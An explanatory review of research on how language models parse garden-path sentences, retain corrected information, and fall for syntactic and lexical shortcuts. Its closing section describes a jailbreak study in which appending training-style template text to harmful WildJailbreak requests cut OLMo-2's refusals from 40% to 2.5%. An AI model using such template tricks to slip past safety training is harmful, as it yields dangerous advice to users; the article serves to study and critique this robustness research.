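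The measure still predicted too small a slowdown. It also did no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences within a structure are hard. The researchers point out that sentences of one type have nearly the same structure, so the measure has little to distinguish them by. The main result is therefore weaker than the test's 72 garden-path sentences suggest, because the measure succeeded mostly at ordering three structures by difficulty. In preliminary tests, other ways of drawing the structure and measuring the change often failed to produce the human pattern. The title's phrase "the driver" of difficulty is too strong for now, although the idea does explain something that word surprisal gets wrong.

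### Why surprisal doesn't measure understanding

Models assign higher surprisal to the words where people slow down, which is evidence that their predictions favor the wrong parse. But surprisal at that word can't show whether a model recovers, because the model calculates a word's probability before processing it, and any reanalysis comes later.

GPT-2's surprisal rises at the disambiguating word, but in Li and colleagues' test the model still favoured "yes" after that word when asked about the misreading. A large model may show only mild surprisal at the word and still give the wrong answer, and a model that gives the word a very low probability could correct its parse and answer well.

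Human readers can also slow down at a garden-path sentence and still misread it. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, reduced relatives caused the longest delays, but readers correctly answered only 44% of questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?"

A standard model does about the same amount of computation for an unexpected token as for an expected one, whereas people slow down at unexpected words and often reread. A reasoning model can spend extra time thinking about a sentence, but none of these studies tested a reasoning model or a chatbot. The largest model in the eye-tracking comparison had 12 billion parameters, so we don't know how much surprisal today's leading models assign to these words.

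## What happens inside a model when the first reading turns out wrong?

Surprisal can't show what happens to the wrong parse after the disambiguating word, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller examined the model's states just before the disambiguating word and those it uses to answer questions. Xiang Ding studied how a garden-path sentence affects the text that follows it.

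### Features for each reading

A single number in a model's internal state rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each state as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list and to rebuild the state from that description. Because only a few features can be active at once, many correspond to something a person can name, such as "the object of a verb". Researchers also look for features that affect whether a model refuses a request.

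In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller used existing autoencoders for two models, the tiny Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They cut garden-path sentences off before the disambiguating word:

After the politician signed the bill ...

A comma can follow "the bill" if it is the object of "signed", and "was" can follow if it is the subject of a new clause. The difference between the probabilities of these two continuations indicates which parse the model favours. For NP/S sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song ...", the two continuations were a full stop and "was".

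Both models favoured the wrong parse in the politician sentences but the correct one in the guitarist sentences. Replacing "signed" with "arrived", which can't take an object, should have made Pythia strongly favour "was". It only brought the preference to about zero, perhaps because a writer would normally put a comma after "arrived".

Hanna and Mueller then estimated how much each feature contributed to this preference. The direct method would be to switch off one feature at a time and rerun the model, but there are tens of thousands of features per component. They used an approximation instead:

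effect ≈ a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the feature's activity, m is the difference between the two probabilities, and ∂m/∂a is how fast m changes as a changes. This slope was averaged over ten steps between zero and the feature's actual activity.

In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. The researchers inspected them all by hand. Most were in the early layers and responded to a single word. Later layers had features for subjects, objects and places where a subordinate clause could end. The clause-ending features separate the two parses well, since the clause ends at "bill" in the wrong parse and at "signed" in the correct one.

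So the model's preference depends partly on grammar and partly on cruder cues. For example, the word "the" is equally compatible with both parses, but the feature that detects it still pushed the model towards one of them.

To test whether the grammatical features matter, the researchers changed them while the model was running. At "bill" they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and they made the end-of-clause features active at "signed" instead. Pythia then preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The intervention also worked on nearly 8,000 other sentences of each type. The results were less clear in Gemma. The intervention made a full stop more likely than "was" in the guitarist sentences, but only at about 0.4%, so nearly all the probability was on other continuations.

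In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) had already used probes to predict which continuation a model would favour and to intervene on its states. Hanna and Mueller object that the probe assumes a particular parsing procedure, which the model probably doesn't use.

The lists of features meant to explain the model's preference are far from complete. The standard check, called faithfulness, removes every feature not on the list and measures how much of the preference remains. A score of 1 means the listed features reproduce the full model's preference.

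| Faithfulness | "The politician signed the bill" type | "The guitarist knew the song" type |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

A score of 3.48 means that the listed features alone produce a difference more than three times as large as the full model's, probably because the list lacks many features that favour the wrong parse. The scores are this poor even though the researchers left all the features in the earliest layers switched on. A score close to 1 would require many hundreds of features for Pythia and thousands for Gemma, too many to inspect by hand. The interventions are therefore better evidence than the lists, but they show only that the grammatical features influence the prediction, not how much of it they explain.

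### Two readings at once

Frazier and Rayner thought that human readers commit to one parse at a time. Hanna and Mueller tested whether a model does the same by checking which features were active in the ambiguous sentences. They found that features for both readings were active. On average, more than half of the features in each group were active, which is a high share for features that are inactive on almost all text.

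They also trained a probe to identify the relation between the verb and the noun. It gave moderate probability both to the noun being the verb's object and to the two being unrelated. This is weaker evidence, because the probe also gave some probability to the impossible reading when the sentence was unambiguous.

If a model represents both readings, it already has the correct one when it reaches the disambiguating word. But it may not treat the sentence as ambiguous. Hanna and Mueller found no mechanism that detects the conflict between the two readings or decides between them, and they leave open whether one exists.

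### Answering a question about the sentence

A model that has seen the whole sentence could answer "Did the boy feed the chicken?" in two ways. It could go back to the subject and object features it computed earlier and select the right ones, which Hanna and Mueller call repair. Or it could work out the structure again from the words, which they call reanalysis.

Pythia couldn't be used for this test because it gave the same answer to nearly every question. Gemma answered 83% of questions correctly for NP/S sentences and 71% for sentences like the one about the politician. The researchers listed the features behind Gemma's answers and compared them with the features that had influenced its predictions. The overlap was 0% for NP/S sentences and 0.2% for the other type.

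Changing the earlier features also had little effect on the answers. Switching off the ten that most favoured the wrong parse of the politician sentences raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.9%, which is one more correct answer out of 48. The features that mattered most for the answers had little to do with sentence structure. Many promoted "yes" or "no", and some of the "yes" features also responded to phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its first parse nor builds a new one the way people are thought to.

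This would help explain why comprehension questions are an unreliable measure of parsing. But the conclusion rests on a failure to find something with a tool that misses a great deal. The earlier lists consisted largely of word detectors, and the questions came with the same sentences, so one would expect at least some of those detectors to appear on both lists. Hardly any did, which suggests that each list captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

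Sparse autoencoders may also be poorly suited to sentence structure. Lubana, Rager and colleagues, including Mueller (2025), argue in *Priors in Time* that the standard version treats the model's state at each word as if it were independent of the others. But the states at the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in the current one. Their alternative divides each state into a part predictable from the preceding text and a part that is new.

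They tried both methods on Gemma-2-2B with sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Grouping words by the similarity of their standard features matched the wrong parse, while grouping them by the predictable part matched the correct one. Standard features might therefore hide the kind of structure that Hanna and Mueller failed to find.

However, the evidence for this is thin. Lubana and colleagues measured similarity and didn't test whether the model uses the predictable part to parse the sentence. In their main numerical result, from 50 sentences written by GPT-5, the similarities between the parts of a sentence hardly changed when they replaced "The old man the boat" with the unambiguous "The sailors man the boat". They take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the structure, but a measure that didn't respond to the parse at all would give the same result.

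### What the abandoned parse does to later text

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just read or heard, an effect called structural priming. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) used this effect to test whether an abandoned parse stays active. Participants read garden-path sentences of the same type as the deer sentence, then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". In the first experiment, 33.6% of completions gave the verb an object after a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% when a comma had prevented the garden path. The wrong parse apparently left a trace, either in memory or because readers never fully reanalysed the sentence.

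Ding adapted this experiment to 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model received a complete sentence, the prime, followed by a new fragment. The main measure compares two ways of punctuating the fragment:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

The words are the same in both. In the first, the baby is the object of "washed", and in the second it starts a new clause, so a higher L means that the model leans more towards an object. The primes came in sets like this one:

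| Label | Prime | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Garden path: no comma, and the verb can take an object |
| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No comma, but the verb can't take an object |
| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Comma, and the verb can take an object |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Comma, and the verb can't take an object |
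| TB | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | No comma, and the deer really is the object |

Comparing only GP with CUE would be misleading, because a model might learn from GP that this writer leaves out commas. Comparing only GP with NB would mix up the abandoned parse with the difference between "hunted" and "slept". Ding therefore combined four of the primes:

A = (GP − NB) − (CUE − NC)

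Each label stands for the average L after that prime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1.1 after GP, 0.2 after NB, 0.5 after CUE and 0.3 after NC. Without a comma, "hunted" raises L by 0.9 compared with "slept". With a comma, where the deer can't be the object, "hunted" still raises L by 0.2, so 0.2 must come from the verb itself. A is the remaining 0.7, the part of the increase that occurs only when the comma is missing and the verb can take an object, which is when the wrong parse arises.

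In the main test, A averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. It was positive in all 22 models, though too small to distinguish from zero in Pythia-160M. A parse that the sentence had already ruled out influenced the next sentence 76% as much as a correct one did (the TB prime, in which the deer really is the object). Ding calls this effect a residue. It was smaller on a new set of sentences (a median of 0.36 nats) and larger on those of Christianson and colleagues (1.05).

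One of two further primes, "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", tested whether the residue was only a habit of omitting commas. It has the same verb and no comma, but "they" can't be an object. If the habit were the whole explanation, this prime should have worked as well as the garden path. The garden path's effect was 0.47 nats larger, so about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could be an object.

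The other prime was "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods". It contains the words "hunted the deer", but the grammar never allows the deer to be the object. It produced only 12% of the residue in the typical model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In those models, much of the effect may come from the verb and noun being side by side rather than from a parse of the whole sentence.

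The residue also appeared when 12 of the models wrote their own continuations. By the same four-way comparison, they gave the verb an object 5.0 percentage points more often. The similar human difference of 4.5 points is not directly comparable, because it comes from a plain comparison of garden-path and comma primes. When Ding made that plain comparison for the models, seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models used objects less often after garden-path primes than after comma primes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 17.6 points.

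After a garden-path prime, up to 29% of the models' continuations copied it by being garden-path sentences too. These count as having no object, which lowered the models' object count. Without them, all 12 models used more objects after a garden path, by a median of 10 points. The human participants spoke their completions aloud, so punctuation didn't affect their results.

### An effect in the opposite direction

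A model that copies a garden-path sentence has picked up its correct structure, in which the verb has no object. Ding calls this adaptation, and it works against the residue of the old parse. The study measured adaptation by the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". If the old parse still has influence, the model should treat "the baby" as the object of "washed", and the surprisal of "cried" should be higher. If the model has adapted, the surprisal should be lower.

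The prime hardly mattered on average. The four-way contrast averaged 0.05 nats, and it was positive in some models and negative in others. The prime could have no effect, or it could have two effects that roughly cancel out.

Theories of priming in people suggest how to separate the two. According to one theory, people reuse a structure because it is still active, so the effect should grow with how strongly the reader expected an object after "hunted". According to another, people learn from wrong predictions, so the effect should grow with how unexpected "ran" was. Ding found both patterns. In all 22 models, surprisal at "cried" was higher when the model had more strongly expected an object. In 21 of them, it was lower when "ran" had been more surprising.

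Sentences with a surprising disambiguating word may also differ in other ways, so Ding ran a stricter test that kept each prime the same up to "the deer" and changed only what came next. In three models, a more surprising continuation again lowered surprisal at the later garden path. In the other two, which had not shown this pattern before, it made no difference, as predicted. The stricter test covered only five models. The adaptation appeared in only six of nine models for reduced relatives, and it did not appear for NP/S sentences.

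### Where the model keeps the old parse

Because attention is causal, "ran" can't change the states at "the deer", which still represent the deer as an object. When the model later reaches the nurse and the baby, the architecture lets it draw on those states or on the states at "ran into the woods", which it computed once the correct parse was clear. Only an experiment can show which ones it uses.

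To find out, Ding used activation patching. He replaced the states at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already a subject, and the program then recalculated the rest of the prime. In one test, the model processed the nurse fragment using the replaced states at "the deer" and the original states everywhere else. In the other, it used the recalculated states at "ran into the woods" and the original states everywhere else. The table gives the share of the residue that remained in six of the nine models and in all nine together.

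| Model | New states at "the deer" | New states at "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |
| All nine models | 37% | 101% |

In every model, the noun carried more of the residue than the main clause. In the two largest models, the noun carried nearly all of the residue, although the margin of error allows for about a fifth to remain. Changing the main clause nearly doubled the residue in those two models, which makes sense if the main clause carries the adaptation that normally reduces it. The surprisal of "cried" also fits this, since new states at the noun lowered the contrast in all nine models and new states at the main clause raised it.

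How much residue the new states removed depended on whether they represented the deer as an object. To rule out other causes, such as information about the comma, Ding used states from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, and 4% to 47% of the residue remained in the seven models tested. Ding also checked whether any replacement would remove the residue by disrupting the model. When the new states came from another copy of the garden-path sentence, preceded by "It was a quiet morning", 70% to 111% remained.

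The study couldn't narrow this down to one direction in the model's states. A probe could distinguish objects from subjects with at least 96% accuracy, but in four of seven models, shifting the states along the direction it found removed no more of the residue than random shifts did. A probe can evidently detect information that is only part of what the model uses.

Slattery and colleagues suggested that misreadings linger in people because two sentence structures compete. Ding points out that in models the two readings are at different positions in the context, the old one at the noun and the new one in the main clause. The comparison with people is only an analogy, because researchers can't alter a reader's memory of "the deer" the way they can alter a model's internal representation of it.

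The residue doesn't seem to explain why models answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?". In ten models, the sentences that produced more "yes" answers did not produce a larger residue, even though both measures were consistent. This result, obtained without sparse autoencoders, agrees with Hanna and Mueller's finding that models use different features to answer questions than to predict the next word.

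The study as a whole calls for some caution. Ding chose the formula for A after looking at the first two models. The later experiments had predictions fixed in advance, but not all of them held. On the fresh sentences, for example, the expected link between object expectation and surprisal appeared in only 6 of 15 models. An attempt to strengthen the wrong parse with an introductory sentence ("The man had been tracking the deer since dawn") failed its check, so the causal evidence comes from changing internal states in at most nine models. All the sentences were in English, and the models continued plain text instead of answering in a chat.

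### Statements that a later sentence corrects

A garden-path sentence overrides a parse without saying so. Ding also tested explicit corrections:

The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday. To confirm, the meeting is on ...

In the control version, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" still appeared but was never the day of the meeting. In eight of nine models, the corrected statement made "Thursday" more likely relative to "Monday" than the control did. The difference was 0.6 to 2.3 nats, which multiplies the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by about 2 to 10. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected statement made "Thursday" relatively less likely than the control did.

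Ding says that these eight models "still prefer" a value after it has been corrected, but the measure doesn't show that, because the odds of the corrected value, say "Thursday", can rise tenfold while "Monday" stays the more likely answer.

The old value mostly reached the answer by a different route from the old parse. Ding tested this by blocking attention between particular parts of the text. In six models, the effect persisted when the answer couldn't draw on the original statement directly, and disappeared only when none of the later words could. The old value had therefore passed into the states of words in between, including the correction. In Llama-3.1-70B and two Qwen models, blocking the direct connection halved or removed the effect, so those models drew on the old statement directly, as they had with "the deer". Ding hadn't predicted this difference, and all 200 test items came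 from ten templates, so the details may not hold for more natural corrections.

Other studies have found that old information persists when a text keeps updating the same fact. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of values for the same item and had to report the latest one. When they were wrong, they usually gave an earlier value. With few updates, it tended to come from just before the last update, but with more updates it came from further back. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted memory of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested, the opposite of what experiments with people typically show. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

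*Learning to Forget* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore the old values helps only slightly, and attributes this to attention having no way to switch off an outdated entry. Attention can still give an entry very little weight, though, and *When Context Changes* (2026) suggests that errors arise when it favours the wrong entry. The study examined Pythia-160M's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words each state draws on. When the model gave an old value, one head's weight on the current value was 0.40 instead of 0.75, and another's was 0.08 instead of 0.57. The information available at the current value had hardly changed. But removing heads that favoured the current value caused no more of these errors than removing random heads, so it isn't clear that any particular head is responsible.

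Ding also connects these results with models' reluctance to retract their own wrong answers, which Yang and Jia (2025) studied in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*. That may be a different problem, because Yang and Jia's probes, which were meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, did not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. If the model never detected the mistake, it had no corrected version to compete with the old one.

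Ding concludes that when facts change, removing the outdated text from a model's context should work better than adding a correction after it. The study didn't compare the two, but with causal attention, a correction can't change the states the model has already computed for the original statement.

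## When does the pattern of a sentence override its meaning?

When a model responds to the pattern of a sentence instead of its meaning, researchers treat this as a failure of robustness. For text, robustness has two parts.

### Two ways to fail

Take a model f and two inputs, x and x′. The model is adversarially robust if it meets both of these conditions, even when someone has picked the inputs to trip it up:

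- If x and x′ mean the same, f(x) and f(x′) should be the same.
- If x and x′ differ in meaning in a way that matters for the task, f(x) and f(x′) should differ.

The qualifier "in a way that matters" is needed because "Where is Paris?" and "Where is Lyon?" mean different things but share the answer "France". Both conditions are necessary because a model that gives the same answer to everything always meets the first.

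A shortcut is a rule that usually gives the right answer on the training data but isn't right in general. Suppose a model has learned to name a country whenever a question starts with "Where is". It may fail on "Which country is Paris in?" even though it can answer "Where is Paris?", which means the same thing. It may also answer "France" to "Where is the nearest pharmacy in Paris?", when the right answer is the pharmacy's location.

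*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) distinguishes oversensitivity from overstability. Image classifiers are known for oversensitivity, meaning that a change in the pixels too small to see can alter their answer. An overstable language model misses the change in meaning between "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" and treats them as the same statement.

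### Three older tests

Jia and Liang tested overstability by adding a distracting sentence to Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model switched its answer to Jeff Dean. The cause was overstability, since the model treated a sentence about a different game as if it were about the Super Bowl. The error looks like oversensitivity because the model's answer changed when the correct one didn't.

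Across sixteen models, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 75 to 36 when the test used whichever of up to five added sentences lowered the score most. With one sentence picked at random, the models averaged about 47, while people's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) tested oversensitivity by training a network to rewrite sentences in a requested grammatical structure. For example, it turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". They then looked for sentences that a model classified correctly but misclassified in at least one paraphrase. Their method found many more of these than translating sentences into Czech and back, which mostly swapped individual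 words. Some of the changed answers were not mistakes, since crowdworkers in a separate quality check judged that 18% of the network's paraphrases did not mean the same as the original.

The third test, HANS, concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models said "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. They wrote sentence pairs on which three versions of this shortcut fail:

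| Shortcut: accept the second sentence if it is | First sentence | Second sentence, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete clause or phrase of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

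Models can pick up these shortcuts because they nearly always work. In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, 2,158 examples fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on HANS when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

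Some HANS items are NP/S garden paths. "The judges heard the actors resigned" doesn't imply "The judges heard the actors", but a model that took "the actors" as the object of "heard" would predict that it does. Misparsing doesn't explain the other errors as easily. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", even though each sentence has only one parse. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT does well on other tests that require distinguishing subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information and didn't use it.

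### Do newer models still take the shortcuts?

Training on the right examples can nearly eliminate a particular weakness. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained a small model called ELECTRA partly on distracting sentences like Jia and Liang's. The model then answered 89.9% of questions with a distractor exactly right, compared with 90.7% of ordinary ones. However, the test used the same kind of distractor as the training.

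GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did worse when given distractors written for newer systems. Its F1 score fell from 74.6 to 55.8 in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (2023), and from 91.1 to 77.0 in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which added four misleading paragraphs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT trained in the usual way still scores between 1% and 10% on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail.

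Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for shortcuts in eight large models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted every noun from pairs of sentences and measured how much of each model's performance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% therefore keeps about 65% of its performance above chance.

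On MNLI, every model that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72%. The same models kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool models. Grok 4.7, the one reasoning model, kept similar percentages on both, but it answered only 400 items from each. The gap is probably because MNLI's second sentences contain clues to the answer. For example, MNLI's writers often used "not" or "never" when they had to contradict the first sentence.

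The models might instead have memorised MNLI, so the researchers had new pairs written, some in MNLI's style and some without the known giveaways. All eight models kept more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers deleted words like "not" and "the" but left the nouns and verbs, all seven models they tested kept more on the pairs without the giveaways.

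So today's models do use these shortcuts. But they were right on 93% to 98% of intact pairs without the giveaways, so they can also draw the inference properly. A model that relies on a giveaway when half the sentence is missing may not do so when it can read the whole sentence. The same doubt applies to experiments in which models answer nonsense questions.

### A nonsense question about Paris

In the best-known of these experiments, the shortcut is the grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions often have this template and food questions seldom do, a model might learn to recognise a geography question by its template alone.

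The researchers call a template t spuriously predictive of a domain d (a subject area or type of fact) when

P(t | d) is much larger than P(t)

This means the template is far more common in that domain than in the data as a whole. If a training set had 17 equally common domains, each with its own template, P(t | d) would be 1 and P(t) would be 1/17.

To find out what a model relies on, they reworded each prompt in up to five ways:

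| Version | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No | None |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes | France |

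A model that relies on meaning should answer the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions and fail on the other two. A model that relies on the template should also answer the exact and synonym versions, but it should struggle with the paraphrase and answer the other two, giving "France" for the nonsense version. Shaib and colleagues report that a model did answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

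The main experiment fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 statements based on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own template. The country template produced statements like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", and the model had to supply "France".

They then tested each pair of names in its usual template (in-domain) and in the template of another type of fact (cross-domain). "France" counted as the correct answer in both cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, in-domain first.

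| Version | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

In the exact version, moving a pair to another template lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model's score fell the most. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction tuning gave similar results. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but only in-domain. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to link templates to domains, and that this link can override a prompt's meaning.

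### What the scores rule out

A model might output "France" simply because it has memorised that Paris goes with France. The cross-domain test controls for this, because such a model would output "France" whatever the template. The large drops show that memorised pairs can't be the whole explanation.

The other versions are meant to rule out two more possibilities. A model that had memorised the training sentences would do well only on the exact version. A model that had linked particular words to a domain would also do well on synonyms, but would fail on antonyms and nonsense. Under the researchers' scheme, a model that relies on the template should do well on antonyms and nonsense in-domain, but much worse cross-domain.

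OLMo-2 meets this standard for antonyms but not for nonsense. It got only 13% to 24% of the nonsense prompts right in the familiar template and did slightly better in an unfamiliar one. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to produce "France", the model should have done clearly better in the familiar template. The Paris question is an unusual case, because the models usually got nonsense prompts wrong in this experiment. Adam Zewe, however, wrote in MIT News that they often still answered correctly when the question was "complete nonsense".

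The high antonym scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In the antonym of the statement about Paris and France, Paris "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" France. Lacking a detachment means being attached, so the sentence is odd but hardly means the opposite, and "France" is still a reasonable completion.

A bigger problem is that the meaning of these statements doesn't determine a single answer. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral so that no word would hint at the type of fact. But Catalonia has "a fundamental association" with Spain, with Barcelona and with the Catalan language. After training, the template was the model's best clue to which one the researchers wanted. When they put Catalonia into a template that had been used in training to say what kind of thing something is, a model answered "province". They marked this wrong because they expected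 "Spain", although "province" is the kind of answer that had followed that template in training. The experiment shows that models readily learn to treat a template as a signal, but not that a template can override a clear meaning, because the meaning of the prompts was unclear.

The controls also don't rule out that the models are guessing what the question was meant to be. Someone who receives the message "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" might take it for a garbled question about where Paris is. Cao and Schuler found that larger models tend to carry on as if a mistake in a sentence were a typing error. A reader guessing the intended question would also use the template as a clue, so guessing and template-matching predict similar scores. Training the models to say when a question makes no sense, then testing whether they still answered "France", would help separate the two explanations.

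### GPT-4o and Llama 4

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. They took tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of phrasings. In one task, Sentiment140, the model decides whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, and in another, E-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table again gives the in-domain percentage first.

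| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, tweets | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| GPT-4o, tweets | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, tweets | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| OLMo-2 7B, inference | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
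| GPT-4o, inference | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |
| GPT-4o mini, inference | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 | 63 → 50 | 16 → 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, inference | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |

Llama 4 showed almost no effect on the inference task, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. GPT-4o's scores on nonsense didn't change for tweets, and GPT-4o mini's went up. On two other tasks, most scores also fell cross-domain, but a few rose.

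The drops are hard to interpret because "in-domain" has a different meaning here. The researchers didn't know which phrasings each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a phrasing as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it and as cross-domain if it didn't. They also left out examples that a model got right with every phrasing. A synonym version differs from the exact one by only a few words, so a model will naturally do better on it where it succeeded with the exact version than where it failed. Any model sensitive to wording would therefore show a drop, whether or not it linked templates to domains.

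The samples also seem to have been tiny, since all of Llama 4's in-domain scores on tweets are multiples of one sixth and GPT-4o mini's are multiples of one eighth. OLMo-2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the two tasks. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

The antonym questions about tweets are the most direct evidence that a question's familiar pattern can override its actual meaning. One was "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", followed by the three labels. For a positive tweet, the right answer is "negative" or "neutral". GPT-4o mini answered "positive" in two of the three replies printed in the study, as if the "not" weren't there. The model may have matched a familiar pattern, or it may have treated the question as one nobody would really ask. Either way, it broke the second condition of robustness, because its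 answer didn't change when the meaning did.

### Templates and refusals

The researchers then tested whether a template from harmless training data could stop a model from refusing. They took 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset that OLMo-2's developers had drawn on to fine-tune it. They left each request unchanged, unlike experiments that alter a request's grammatical mood or turn it into a poem, but added text modelled on one of two kinds of training task: step-by-step explanations, which had no refusals in the training data, or maths problems. For each kind of task, they tried ten variants of the added text, based on the same five versions as before. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 refused.

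| Added text modelled on | Refusals before | Lowest after | Highest after | Variants that lowered refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanations | 40.0% | 2.5% | 54.9% | 9 of 10 |
| Maths problems | 39.9% | 18.9% | 78.5% | 2 of 10 |

The fall in refusals from 40% to 2.5% is the most extreme of twenty results. The maths text increased refusals in eight cases out of ten, according to the table by Shaib and colleagues, although they write that it also reduced them, by a smaller amount.

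The results don't fit an explanation based on templates very well either. The 2.5% refusal rate came from text that repeated the training data word for word. Replacing its words with synonyms preserved the template and the meaning, yet refusals went back up to 36%. In the other arrangement, the same change raised refusals from 13% to 38%. The model seems to have responded mostly to the exact words. Replacing the original words with nonsense lowered refusals to 21.5% in one arrangement and raised them to 54.9% in the other, so adding text of any kind can shift the rate a good deal.

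A lower refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a higher attack success rate, because a model that doesn't refuse may still write something useless. The study includes several answers in which the model clearly understood the request and gave harmful advice, often mixed with warnings, but it doesn't report how common such answers were.

According to the abstract, the method also works on GPT-4o. The main evidence for an OpenAI model is a single example, in which GPT-4o mini gave advice on deliberately failing a job interview. The researchers counted a refusal as the correct response, but few people would call the request harmful.

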